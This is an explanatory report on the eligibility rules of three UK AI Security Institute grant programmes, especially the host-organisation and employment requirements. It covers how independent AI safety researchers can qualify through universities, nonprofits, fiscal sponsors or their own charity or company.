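# Host-organisation requirements in UK AI Security Institute grants and what they mean for independent researchers

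## The three AISI grant programmes and the organisations they fund

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. It also funds research by people outside government, but it pays the money to organisations, not individuals. AI safety researchers who belong to no organisation therefore need a university, charity or company to receive the money on their behalf.

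The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of research policy. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the documents for its first grant programme use that name. It changed its name on 14 February 2025, according to its note above an older post about its grants.

Between October 2024 and September 2025, AISI took applications under three programmes: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) helped run the Systemic AI Safety Grants and is one of the Alignment Project's backers. UKRI is the public body that oversees the country's research councils, which mostly fund universities and research institutes, and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation.

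The host organisation is the legal entity that signs the grant agreement, receives the money and is accountable for the spending. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute's published answers to applicants, states that the agreement binds only the funders and the host, and that the host receives the money directly, pays any collaborators and bears the risk if they fail to deliver. The lead applicant is the named person responsible for the application and the project (the systemic grants used the term "project lead"). An independent researcher is someone who does research without a job at any organisation that could hold a grant for it. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that receives and administers funds for a project with no legal entity of its own, so it is one possible host for an independent researcher.

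### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced the first programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, offered up to £8.5 million and named UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as partners. The programme covers "systemic" safety, which concerns the society around an AI model more than the model itself. One example in the announcement was research on curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

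In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), a notice published the same day, the AI Safety Institute already asked for applicants in the UK with a link to a host organisation that could receive the funds. The host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or a part of government. AISI narrowed these terms when the call opened.

It opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, with the rest of the money to follow "in due course" as AISI launched further phases. AISI planned about 20 grants of up to £200,000, each for spending over 12 months from 5 February 2025. The £4 million was exactly enough for 20 grants at the maximum.

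Two kinds of organisation could hold a grant under the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the call on the government's grants website, and both had to be in the UK:

- an organisation already registered as eligible for UKRI funding, which in practice means most universities and a number of recognised research institutes
- a non-academic organisation eligible for UK government subsidies that would provide "an innovation or research environment of international standing".

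The second route was open to companies and charities if they met a condition about quality. A university department could rely on its registration, but a small charity or a two-person company had to show that its research environment met the required standard, and probably few could do so comfortably. This mattered a good deal to independent researchers, because the small organisations most likely to host them also had to do the most to show that they qualified.

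Researchers abroad could join as co-leads but could not lead a project. In the frequently asked questions for its call, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute (AISI) capped international partners' share at 30% of a grant's total cost. UKRI would pay the UK organisation, which would pass on the foreign partner's portion. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, handled the applications, peer review and award process, while AISI made the final choice of projects. AISI also warned that it might use partial randomisation, a limited lottery, to decide which applications went from the first sift to the expert panel.

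AISI chose 20 projects, which it had described as exploratory work to inform larger grants in a second phase. It told applicants that details would come later, but the second phase does not appear to have opened, and it is unclear what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. When AISI answered questions about the Alignment Project in August 2025, it encouraged unsuccessful phase-one applicants to apply to that programme instead.

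### The Challenge Fund

AISI dropped the requirement that the host be in the UK for its second programme, the Challenge Fund. It launched the fund on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for research on problems such as the misuse of AI, attacks on AI systems and human oversight of systems that act autonomously. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

Challenge Fund grants go to institutions, although researchers have the ideas and do the work. The UK government's launch announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, could easily mislead an independent researcher because it promised grants to "researchers and non-profit organisations worldwide", as if either could receive one. The AI Security Institute was more exact on its grants page, where it invited researchers based at eligible academic institutions and nonprofits,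 in the UK or abroad.

That description did not include companies, which the systemic grants had accepted. The Challenge Fund was therefore open to hosts in more countries than its predecessor, but to fewer types of host. A nonprofit in Berlin or California could now hold an AISI grant, and so could one acting as a fiscal sponsor, if it passed AISI's checks. A British start-up that might have hosted a systemic grant a few months earlier had no obvious way to qualify.

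One official record seems to contradict this. In a notice on the government's contracts website, the AI Security Institute (2025) marked the opportunity as suitable for small and medium-sized enterprises and unsuitable for voluntary, community and social enterprises, which nearly reverses the fund's own terms. The notice also lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date of the contract. Somebody probably filled in a procurement form that did not suit a grant, and the terms on the grants page are the better guide.

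The fund's timetable allowed up to 30 weeks from application to decision, although AISI had spoken at launch of naming successful projects within 12. AISI took up to 12 weeks to shortlist expressions of interest, the short first-stage applications. Shortlisted applicants then spent four to six weeks developing a full proposal with advice from a research sponsor, a member of AISI's staff, and AISI took up to 12 more weeks to decide. An outsider who had persuaded an organisation to host a project could therefore need it to stay willing for more than half a year before any work began.

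Three months after the launch, AISI had received over a hundred applications. It had also heard complaints, and its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced clearer guidance on costs and an earlier payment schedule, partly to help smaller organisations take part. The fund closed on 1 August 2025.

### The Alignment Project

By then AISI had opened its third and largest programme, the Alignment Project. It funds research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and on ways of controlling systems that do not. Applications were again open for six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Shortlisted applicants had until 15 October to submit a full proposal, and AISI planned to announce decisions between 5 and 19 November.

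AISI advertised a much larger fund of £15 million, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million and possibly more for some projects. It could offer this much because it was no longer the only funder. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* named nine backers at the launch, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who joined later, bringing the total to 16, and the first round paid out over £27 million.

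To reach the expression of interest stage, an applicant had to confirm that the organisation named on the form fell into one of three categories, which AISI defined in the same guidance. An "academic institution" is one "eligible to receive funding from the research funding agency of the country" where it is based. The examples were eligibility for funding from the Research Councils in the UK, the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health in the United States, and the European Research Council in the EU. A "relevant non-profit" is "a legal entity operated for a collective, public or social benefit" that is registered as such in its own country, for instance with the Charity Commission in the UK or as a 501(c)(3), the main tax category for American charities. A "relevant for-profit" is a primarily commercial organisation.

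These criteria concern legal status and do not include the "international standing" that the systemic grants had required of non-academic hosts. A charity that two researchers registered last year would count as a relevant nonprofit, as would an American fiscal sponsor with 501(c)(3) status, though either would still have to pass due diligence checks on its finances and registration. An unregistered group of researchers would not qualify, however good its work. On paper, this was the easiest of the three calls in which to find or create an eligible host.

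AISI told applicants that only some members of the coalition would accept for-profit applicants, and that these applicants might receive venture capital instead of a grant, with the funder taking a share of the company in return. A researcher who set up a company only to have a legal entity could therefore end up negotiating with an investor.

AISI did more to accommodate independent researchers here than in the earlier calls. It told them they were welcome to apply and would usually be paired with an organisation to receive and manage the grant, but an organisation still had to sign.

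The three calls compare as follows.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 15 October 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Closed | 26 November 2024 | 1 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 |
| Money at launch | £4 million in phase one, of £8.5 million promised | £5 million | £15 million |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more |
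| Where the host could be | UK | Any country | Any country |
| Universities | Yes, if eligible for UKRI funding | Yes | Yes, if eligible for their national research funder |
| Nonprofits | Yes, with a research environment "of international standing" or UKRI eligibility | Yes | Yes, if registered as a nonprofit |
| Companies | Yes, on the same condition as nonprofits | Not among the types invited | Yes, from some funders and possibly as investment |

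### Where the grants stand in December 2026

All three calls have closed. Early in 2026, AISI wrote on the Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* page that it expected applications to reopen that summer. By August, in a notice on the project's front page, *The Alignment Project*, AISI called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely and added that it "does expect to run further academic grant programs". No new call appears to have opened since.

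Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes roughly £600 million of funding that the government set out in October 2026, the largest part of which goes to a biosecurity initiative. AISI's share is an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI could spend this on staff and computing as easily as on outside research, so the increase is not good evidence of a new grants round.

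The word "academic" in the August notice may be loose phrasing for research grants in general. Taken literally, it would limit the next programme to universities and similar institutions, excluding the nonprofits and companies, including fiscal sponsors, that could host an Alignment Project grant. AISI will settle this when it publishes eligibility rules for the next call. Until then, a university is the safer host for a researcher without an employer to approach, since universities qualified under all three earlier programmes and would qualify on either reading.

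## Who can lead an application, who is left out, and why

An independent researcher who finds an eligible host organisation must also meet AISI's rules about who can lead a project. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants and the Alignment Project, the lead had to be an employee, so a university willing to receive the money for an outsider would still have had to employ them.

### The employment test

In its May 2024 notice about the systemic grants, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked only that applicants be "associated with" a host organisation, which a visiting fellow or a charity's regular volunteer could plausibly have claimed to be. When the call opened in October, AISI said in its frequently asked questions that people with no link to any organisation had to be employed by an eligible host to apply. Co-leads, who share the management of a project, also needed a job at an eligible organisation,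 and those abroad needed one at a research organisation in their own country.

For the Challenge Fund, the UK AI Security Institute invited researchers "based at" eligible institutions and gave the details in its application pack. "Based at" is vaguer than "employed by", and on its own leaves it unclear whether an unpaid visiting scholar would qualify.

The AI Security Institute defined affiliation most exactly in the Alignment Project, where from the launch on 30 July 2025 it meant "an employment contract with the host organisation over the duration of the funding". This is stricter than the systemic grants' wording because it sets a minimum length for the contract. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in June cannot lead a project that runs until December unless the university extends the contract.

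However, the same definition applies to the period of the funding, not the date of the application, so a researcher the host does not yet employ could arguably qualify if the host agreed to hire them from the first day of the grant. AISI accepted salaries as a project cost, including those of researchers on fixed-term contracts, so the grant could pay for the job. But AISI never confirmed that a promised job would satisfy the rule. The applicant also had to confirm at the outset that they had authority to begin the application on the organisation's behalf, and a prospective employee has that authority only if the organisation grants it.

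Other public funders accept looser ties to a host organisation. UKRI's *Individual eligibility*, the standard policy for applicants to its research councils (updated May 2026), requires a project lead to have either an employment contract or a "substantial relationship" with the organisation, such as an honorary or emeritus position. The relationship must already exist, and the person must be able to do research there as if they were an employee. Individual calls can depart from this policy, and it does not apply to Innovate UK. Still, UKRI helped to run the systemic grants and could help to run AISI's next programme, so a researcher with an honorary post has reason to check the wording of any new call.

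Researchers can check their own case against the Alignment Project's version of the rule with four questions:

1. Does the organisation that would hold the grant employ the researcher, or has it firmly offered to? A stipend, a private fellowship, an honorary title or a freelance contract does not count.
2. Will the employment contract last until the grant ends?
3. Does the call accept that type of organisation?
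4. Has someone with the power to do so agreed that the researcher may apply in the organisation's name?

Anyone who answers "no" to one of these would have needed AISI to make an exception or to find them a host.

### The offer to pair independent researchers with a host

AISI did offer to find hosts, in answers that it added after a webinar for applicants on 11 August 2025. When someone asked whether teams of one or two people could apply, AISI replied that independent researchers with a good idea could, and that they "may be matched with a host organisation for grant administration purposes", depending on the case. Another question was about the best path for unaffiliated researchers willing to leave jobs in companies. AISI answered that independent researchers were welcome and "will usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation".

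"Will usually be paired" is a stronger promise than "may be matched", and a researcher deciding whether to spend weeks on an application would want to know which one AISI meant. The cautious reading is "may be matched", though neither phrase guarantees a match in any particular case.

AISI left its definition of affiliation unchanged in the same document. An independent researcher could therefore apply, but a lead applicant still needed an employment contract with the host for the whole grant. There are at least three ways to reconcile the two:

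- The sponsoring organisation hires the researcher, who then leads the project as its employee.
- One of the host's own staff becomes the lead applicant, and the researcher joins as a collaborator.
- AISI waives the employment test for researchers whom it pairs with a host.

AISI's wording fits a waiver best, since it describes an organisation that will "receive and manage the grant" and does not mention hiring. But this is a guess, and the arrangement matters a lot to the researcher, who gets a salary and keeps control of the project if the host hires them, but may get neither as a collaborator.

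AISI also did not explain who would look for the host, whether this would happen before or after it had judged the proposal, or what would happen to a good proposal that no organisation wanted to sponsor. Applicants had to confirm that their organisation was of an eligible type before they could start the expression of interest. In the expression of interest, AISI then asked for the organisation's name and legal registration number, according to its application guidance. It is hard to see how someone still waiting for a host could have answered truthfully. Yet the same guidance gives "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's "organisational status", so AISI seems to have expected from the start that some independent researchers would apply.

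Probably few people cleared this up in time, because AISI published the webinar answers on 13 August, the last day for sending in questions. An independent researcher who learned of the offer from those answers had a few hours to ask how it worked and four weeks to apply. If AISI makes a similar offer in a future call, independent researchers would be wise to ask for the details early and look for a host in the meantime.

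Applicants' track records mattered as well as their employment. AISI said it had no preference between a larger team and a single independent researcher, but it warned career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had relevant expertise and had successfully delivered work in the field.

### Roles open to people the host does not employ

A researcher who cannot lead a project can still work on one as a collaborator. In the Alignment Project, collaborators did not need any tie to the host and could be individual consultants, whom the host would pay out of the grant. AISI asked for the five most relevant research outputs of the lead applicant and collaborators combined, so an independent researcher with a good publication record could strengthen an application from a host whose own staff were new to alignment.

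In return, the consultant gives up any direct relationship with the funders, who sign only with the host. If the host changes the plan or drops the consultant, even one who came up with the project, the consultant can rely only on whatever contract they signed with the host.

One of the two formal roles for outsiders in the systemic grants was subcontractor, a person or organisation in the UK that the host paid to deliver a specific piece of work. The host had to follow its own procurement rules, which at a large university can require competing quotes, so the researcher who thought of the project could not be certain of getting the work. UKRI would also normally pay only 80% of the full economic cost (the cost of the work, including a share of overheads). The host had to find the rest, which gave it a reason to prefer its own staff or a cheaper contractor.

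A project partner contributed money, time, data or other help and normally received no funding, except perhaps for minor costs such as travel. This suits a company or charity with its own income, but an individual without a salary would be working for free in exchange for a formal mention in the application. Partners and subcontractors also had to agree with the host who would own the results, and an individual negotiating with a university's contracts office is not in a strong position.

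### Three cases

A freelance researcher who works as a sole trader has no employer and no separate organisation to name on the form, because the law treats her and her business as one. She could have joined a systemic project as a subcontractor or an Alignment Project team as a consultant, but to lead either she would have needed a job. AISI's definition of affiliation sets no minimum hours, so the job could have been part-time, which might have let her keep her other clients. She could also have formed a company and become its employee, but the Alignment Project's funders might then have offered investment instead of a grant, and a new company would have had no accounts to show when AISI checked its finances.

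The AI Security Institute (AISI) said PhD students could collaborate on projects but not lead them, since most in the UK live on stipends and have no employment contract. If a shortlisted application named a student as lead, AISI planned to tell the team to put an employed member in charge, often the student's supervisor, rather than reject the application. The project could then go ahead, and the grant could pay for the student's work on it, though not for a full four-year PhD. A one-term teaching contract would probably not qualify a student to lead, because it would end long before most grants. Dutch and Scandinavian universities commonly employ their doctoral candidates, so students there might have been able to lead.

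The rule is least suited to researchers living on private grants. They may work on AI safety full-time, publish regularly and have already passed one funder's review, but a grant of any length is not an employment contract. If a fiscal sponsor receives the grant on a researcher's behalf, eligibility depends on whether the sponsor employs them or only passes on the money. A researcher on the payroll of a registered nonprofit could have led an Alignment Project application, but one who received the same sum from it as a stipend could not. The private grant itself did not rule anyone out, because AISI allowed funding from other sources as long as applicants declared it.

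### What the award lists show

No independent researcher appears among the holders of the systemic grants. UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the leads and organisations for all 20 projects. Counting each project by the organisation named first gives this result:

| Type of organisation | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 17 |
| National research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) | 1 |
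| Company (Newtons Tree, which works on AI in healthcare) | 1 |
| Public body (the Health and Safety Executive's research centre) | 1 |

A few other companies took part alongside a university or public body. Seabot Maritime, for example, worked on a project led from King's College London. Four projects had a single named lead, so AISI was willing to fund one person's idea, but each lead had an organisation's backing. None of the 20 projects went to the kind of small charity that might host an independent researcher.

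Competition was stiff for everyone. AISI received over 300 applications, external reviewers shortlisted 82, and about one application in 15 won a grant. The Alignment Project's odds were slightly better, at about one in 13. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

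AISI did not break down those 60 awards by type of organisation, but the award holders it named as examples work at universities (Yale, MIT and Stanford) or at LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Other announcements show a similar pattern. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported four Canadian projects funded through CIFAR, a research organisation that supports the country's leading AI academics. Two of the four Canadian award holders are fellows of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2026). In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) said a grant to three of its principal investigators would pay for five researchers to work full-time for two years. None of these announcements mentions an independent researcher or a host that AISI had found for one.

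OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the Alignment Project as a fund for "independent" research, meaning research outside the companies that build the most advanced AI models. That includes work by a Stanford professor, though the word can give the impression that researchers need no host organisation.

These lists are weak evidence of how many people the rule shut out. They may include a few independent researchers who can't be identified, because someone a university hired for a project would appear under the university's name, and the systemic list does not identify subcontractors or partners. The larger gap is people who never applied. Anyone who read in October 2024 that they had to be employed by a host, and so did not apply, is not among the 300. AISI does not appear to have published how many people it turned away as ineligible or how many it paired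 with a host. The number of pairings would show whether the August 2025 offer had any effect.

### The case for the rule

AISI's guidance gives no reason for the employment test, but its other terms suggest several, most obviously accountability for public money. AISI paid for staff time only if a full audit trail supported it, and organisations with a payroll keep such records anyway. AISI also checked applicants' legal registration and financial viability, which are easier to establish for an organisation with a registration number and published accounts than for an individual.

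An employer can also supervise the lead researcher, arrange ethical review, deal with complaints and appoint a replacement if the researcher falls ill. This would explain why the contract must last as long as the grant, since the lead then answers to the host until the final report. Finally, the Alignment Project's funders could ask for a partial refund if a project failed, and a university can repay £200,000 far more easily than most individuals.

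These are good reasons to require a host, but weaker reasons to require that the host employ the lead applicant. An organisation can keep records and repay money whether or not the lead is on its staff, and AISI already let hosts take responsibility for consultants, who might do much of the research. Supervision is the best argument for employment, but UKRI accepts honorary staff as leads. The argument about refunds is weaker because AISI normally paid in arrears and so had little to recover. A charity with two founders and little money might also be no better able to repay a grant than either founder alone.

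### How ARIA contracts with individuals

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, has offered research money to people with no organisation. In its *AI Scientist Call* (2025), ARIA offered up to £500,000 each for five or six projects that would use AI systems to carry out research from hypothesis to written report. It welcomed proposals from students and from individuals, "including those not affiliated with an organisation".

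ARIA could do so more easily because it was buying a service, not giving a grant. Applicants proposed their own contract terms, which had to include certain clauses ARIA required. They then agreed a fixed price with ARIA, which would pay within 30 days of receiving all the deliverables, or possibly after each one. ARIA did not require an external audit, and it would accept a fair report of a failed experiment, with evidence of the work done. Under these terms, a funder has little need for an employer's payroll records, because it does not pay for work until it receives it.

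Most of the risks, however, passed to the researcher, who might have to cover up to nine months of costs before receiving any money and had to compensate ARIA if the work infringed someone else's intellectual property. A claim that a university can afford to pay could ruin an individual.

ARIA also left unclear how an unaffiliated person would sign a contract. Joint bids needed one lead entity to hold the contract, with everyone else as subcontractors. ARIA told an applicant whose company did not yet exist to choose whichever "entity route" would allow them to sign in time, and it would not pay to set up a company. Since the call was open to unaffiliated individuals, they could presumably sign in their own names as sole traders, but ARIA did not say so. Few would have got as far as signing anyway, because applicants needed a working AI system and a way to run laboratory experiments.

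ARIA's approach would suit some of the people AISI's rule excludes. A theorist who needs £50,000 to live on for a year could work under a fixed-price contract with a payment every few months, and AISI would risk little by offering one. Such a contract would suit a researcher with large computing bills much less well, unless someone else could pay the bills upfront.

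## Finding a host organisation

AISI offered to pair independent researchers with a host but did not guarantee one, so most would be wise to look for one themselves. They can take a fixed-term post at a university, get a job at an AI safety nonprofit, join a fiscal sponsor, or register their own charity or company. Which options are feasible depends largely on how soon the call closes. Two of AISI's three calls were open for only six weeks, which is long enough to agree terms with a fiscal sponsor but rarely long enough to register a charity.

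| Route | AISI calls it could have satisfied | Time needed | Cost to the researcher | Usual point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term university post | All three | Weeks to find a backer on the staff, often months to complete the hire | No fee, but the university charges overheads to the grant | Nobody on the staff will back the project |
| Job at a safety nonprofit | Challenge Fund and Alignment Project; systemic grants if in the UK and "of international standing" | Depends on the nonprofit's hiring | No fee, but less control over the research | The nonprofit will not promise a job before the grant is certain |
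| Fiscal sponsor that employs the researcher | Same as a safety nonprofit | From about two weeks | Usually 5% to 14% of the money | The project is too small, or the sponsor is full |
| Own charity | Same as a safety nonprofit | Months, sometimes over a year | Legal work, accounts and finding trustees | The call closes before the charity is registered |
| Own company | Alignment Project, from some funders; systemic grants on the same condition as nonprofits | Days | A registration fee and yearly accounts | No financial history to check |

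### A university post or a job at a nonprofit

An outsider usually needs the support of someone on a university's staff before its administrators will help. The Centre of African Studies at the University of Cambridge expects people seeking external grants to find their own sponsor on the staff, and its grants team won't advise them until they have one (*Fellowships and visitors*). Similarly, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also in Cambridge, a prospective visitor or affiliate develops a proposal with a member of staff, then the centre's strategy group considers it and a departmental committee approves it (*Visitors & Research Affiliates*).

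Visitor status would not have met AISI's employment test, so a researcher should ask for a fixed-term contract from the start. The contract may not need to be in place when they apply, because UKRI requires it only before the grant starts. UKRI (2025) told applicants for its fellowships on AI and metascience (the study of how research is done) that they did not yet need a contract with their host but should already have discussed their plans with it. AISI never confirmed that its own rule worked the same way, but it did let Alignment Project applicants include recruitment time in their plans. Some could ask to start as late as March 2026, which would have given a university several months to complete a hire.

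A university had little to lose by backing an outsider's application, because AISI did not limit the number of applications from one host in either the systemic grants or the Alignment Project. A professor had more to lose in the systemic grants, because AISI allowed each project lead only one application. A professor who led an outsider's bid could not lead one of their own.

An existing AI safety nonprofit is likely to understand the research better and may decide faster. Some organisers of bids for government money suggest that a researcher who finds a very suitable call should ask to join such a nonprofit as an affiliate. This is a good way to approach a nonprofit, but AISI would also have required the affiliate to have an employment contract. A small nonprofit may hesitate to offer one when fewer than one application in ten succeeds. Making the offer conditional on winning the grant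 would limit the nonprofit's risk to the time spent on the application.

### Two forms of fiscal sponsorship

Of the two common types of fiscal sponsorship, only comprehensive sponsorship, also known as Model A, fits a rule that requires an employment contract. The project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which receives the grant, employs the staff and is liable for what they do. Ashgro, an American nonprofit that sponsors AI safety projects, describes this model in its *FAQs* and hires the project lead as an employee.

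In the other form, often called Model C, the project remains separate from the sponsor, which accepts the funder's money and passes it on as a grant to the person or group doing the work. The researcher is then a grantee with no employer, and would have failed AISI's test. Both arrangements are called "fiscal sponsorship", so it is worth asking a sponsor early whether it will employ the researcher and for how long.

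A researcher under comprehensive sponsorship pays a fee and gives up some independence. The sponsor is responsible for everything its projects do, so its own rules apply to hiring, spending and travel, and it has good reason to be cautious. A researcher who later wants to move the project elsewhere will need the sponsor's cooperation.

### Five possible sponsors

The Special Projects programme at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, is the clearest fit for someone in Britain. Rethink can hire through its own UK or US entity and help with visas. In other countries it uses an employer of record, a separate company that formally employs someone on its behalf. This arrangement could cause trouble in a call like the Alignment Project, which required a contract with the host itself. The same problem could arise if Rethink's US entity signed the grant agreement while its UK entity employed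 the researcher.

Getting a place is difficult. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, a rate of about one in 13, although some of the others may have withdrawn. Those 15 projects had spent $19.7 million, an average of about $1.3 million each, and former projects include the research organisations Epoch AI and Apollo Research. The programme therefore seems better suited to new organisations than to one person with a £50,000 grant.

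Ashgro is more welcoming to individuals and gives an independent technical researcher who has won a grant as an example of a good fit. It works with projects in most countries but does not explain how it would employ someone in the UK. It could not have held a systemic grant because it is an American charity.

Convergence Analysis, another American nonprofit, says in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* that it gives a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call. It takes on both employees and contractors for sponsored projects, and has worked with a team in Oxford. It wants projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year (roughly £75,000), start within six months and have strong funding prospects. A project on one of AISI's smallest grants would fall below the spending minimum unless it was short or had other funding.

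Meridian, a research space in Cambridge, designed its 2026 Research Accelerator Week for people without an organisation to support them. According to the listing *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, it would help technical researchers plan projects and find funding, then act as their fiscal sponsor. It would also consider them for visiting researcher stays of 3 to 12 months. The listing's text is labelled as AI-generated, so anyone relying on a similar offer should confirm it with Meridian.

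The listing does not specify whether Meridian would employ the people it sponsored. *Visiting Researcher*, a notice about the longer stays, offers workspace, research management and visa support but does not mention a job. Meridian could probably employ someone in the UK if it chose to, because the legal entity behind the research space is very likely a British company, Meridian Impact CIC. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC* gives the company's address as 53-54 Sidney Street in Cambridge, and CHIRP's *Programme Structure*, the schedule of a research programme that meets at Meridian, gives 54 Sidney Street. The company is a community interest company, which must operate for the benefit of the community.

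Meridian was also awarded a three-year grant of £717,807 in September 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Meridian — Operating Costs*. The Meridian Institute, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names as the first manager of the AI Safety Fund, is a different organisation in the United States.

The Social Change Nest is a general British fiscal host that mostly supports community groups and campaigns. It says in *Looking for a UK Fiscal Sponsor?* that it can usually take on a new group in under two weeks and has moved over £37 million to more than 700 groups since 2020. It describes holding money for groups that have no legal form, but does not mention employing their members. It could therefore suit a private grant to a small research group, but looks like a poor fit for AISI's employment test.

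| Host | Based in | Fee | Could it employ someone in the UK? | Taking new projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | US and UK | Usually from 14% | Yes, through its UK entity | Yes, in 2026 |
| Ashgro | US | Typically 5% to 10% of project income | Perhaps; it employs project leads but has no stated UK entity | Accepts enquiries; ask about capacity |
| Convergence Analysis | US | About 7% of spending | Perhaps; it takes on employees but has no stated UK entity | Yes, a limited number |
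| Meridian | UK | Not stated | Probably, but it does not advertise this | The 2026 week closed to applications on 12 April; ask about other openings |
| The Social Change Nest | UK | Not stated | No sign that it does | Accepts applications |

On a £100,000 grant, the published fees range from about £5,000 to £14,000. A researcher also has to check whether the funder will pay the fee as part of the project's overheads.

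None of the five is known to have held a grant from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They do not appear among the 20 systemic projects or the examples that AISI gave of Alignment Project awards. AISI also published a full list of the 60 Alignment Project awardees. This list is a good place to look for other hosts because the organisations on it have already been through AISI's checks.

### Registering a charity or company

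Researchers who want to keep control may prefer to create their own host. A charity would have been eligible for more of AISI's money than a company, but it takes longer to set up. The London Initiative for Safe AI incorporated on 19 June 2023 (Charity Commission, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*) and joined the charity register almost 19 months later, on 14 January 2025 (Open Charities, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*). Its founders may not have applied straight away, so the regulator may have taken less time than that, but the whole process took far longer than any AISI call was open.

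Under charity law in England and Wales, trustees normally need specific permission to take a salary from their own charity, so a founder who wants to be its paid researcher would usually have to leave the board to others. A community interest company is quicker to set up, and its directors can be paid. AISI's definition of a nonprofit probably covers these companies, but this is worth confirming with AISI because the only British example in the guidance was a registered charity.

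Registering an ordinary company takes only a few days. Passing the AI Security Institute's due diligence checks is harder. For the Alignment Project, these included a search using Spotlight, a government tool for checking grant applicants. The institute said an application would not proceed if the checks suggested financial instability or a risk of fraud.

AISI did not publish the test it used for financial viability, but guidance from other public funders gives some idea of what to expect. The Civil Aviation Authority asks organisations applying to one of its grant schemes to show that they are viable in the short and medium term, and to provide information that it can verify through Companies House or the Charity Commission (CAA, 2025). A company formed last month has no accounts, and its only expected income may be the grant it is applying for. It might still pass if it has savings, a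 signed contract or another grant, so it would help founders to gather that evidence before they apply.

An older company can have the opposite problem if it has already received too much public money. AISI applied a limit of £315,000 over three financial years to "enterprises", meaning organisations that offer goods or services on a market. The limit comes from the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which lets public bodies give small subsidies, known as minimal financial assistance, with few formalities. The new grant counts towards the limit, so a consultancy that had already received £200,000 of this assistance in that period could accept only another £115,000 under the same rule. A larger grant would need a different legal basis.

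Universities and nonprofits are generally exempt from the limit, but this depends on what an organisation does as well as its legal form. AISI said, for example, that a research body that sells AI models might count as an enterprise. A nonprofit that sells training or consultancy might also count as one. However, the Act treats an organisation as an enterprise only to the extent that it trades, so the nonprofit could argue that its research falls outside the limit. A researcher considering a host that trades should ask how much of this assistance it has received, including for other people's projects, because it would all count towards the same limit.

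### What to send a host first

A host has to decide whether the work suits it, whether it can employ the researcher and whether it has time to deal with the grant. Convergence Analysis asks for little at first: a short description of the project, who is funding it and the timeline. For an AISI grant, it would help to send a university or nonprofit slightly more:

- a one-page summary of the research, naming the member of staff or team it fits best
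- a link to the call, with its deadline and the rules on eligible hosts
- the amount requested, a rough budget and the proposed start and end dates
- a CV and up to five relevant papers or other outputs
- the job requested, including its length, hours and location, and whether the researcher needs a visa
- what the host would have to do, such as supply its registration number, pass financial checks and sign the grant agreement

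Most of this can come from a draft application. The Alignment Project's expression of interest allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. A researcher who wrote these before contacting hosts could have sent the same text to several.

The best time to contact a potential host is before the call opens or in its first few days. The AI Security Institute encouraged applicants to involve research and finance offices early, but accepted expressions of interest before the host had given every approval. A researcher therefore needed permission by the deadline to apply in the host's name, but could settle some details later. The systemic grants were less flexible, since hosts had to complete their checks and approvals before the closing date.

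### Funders that pay individuals

Researchers who cannot find a host, or do not want one, can apply to private funders that accept individuals. A private grant can also be a good first step towards an AISI grant, because the funded work adds to the track record that AISI and potential hosts look for.

The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants to individuals and small projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its application process is fairly simple. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who choose projects from public listings. Both took applications all year round in 2026. The AI Alignment Foundation, which was also open to applications that year, offers independent researchers grants and fiscal sponsorship, so it may suit someone who needs money now and a host later.

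The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme accepts applications from individuals. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, with $4.5 million to $5.5 million available each year. The programme reviews applications after deadlines at the end of March, June, September and December, and aims to decide within eight weeks. Recipients send brief progress reports, and it may pay larger grants in instalments that depend on progress.

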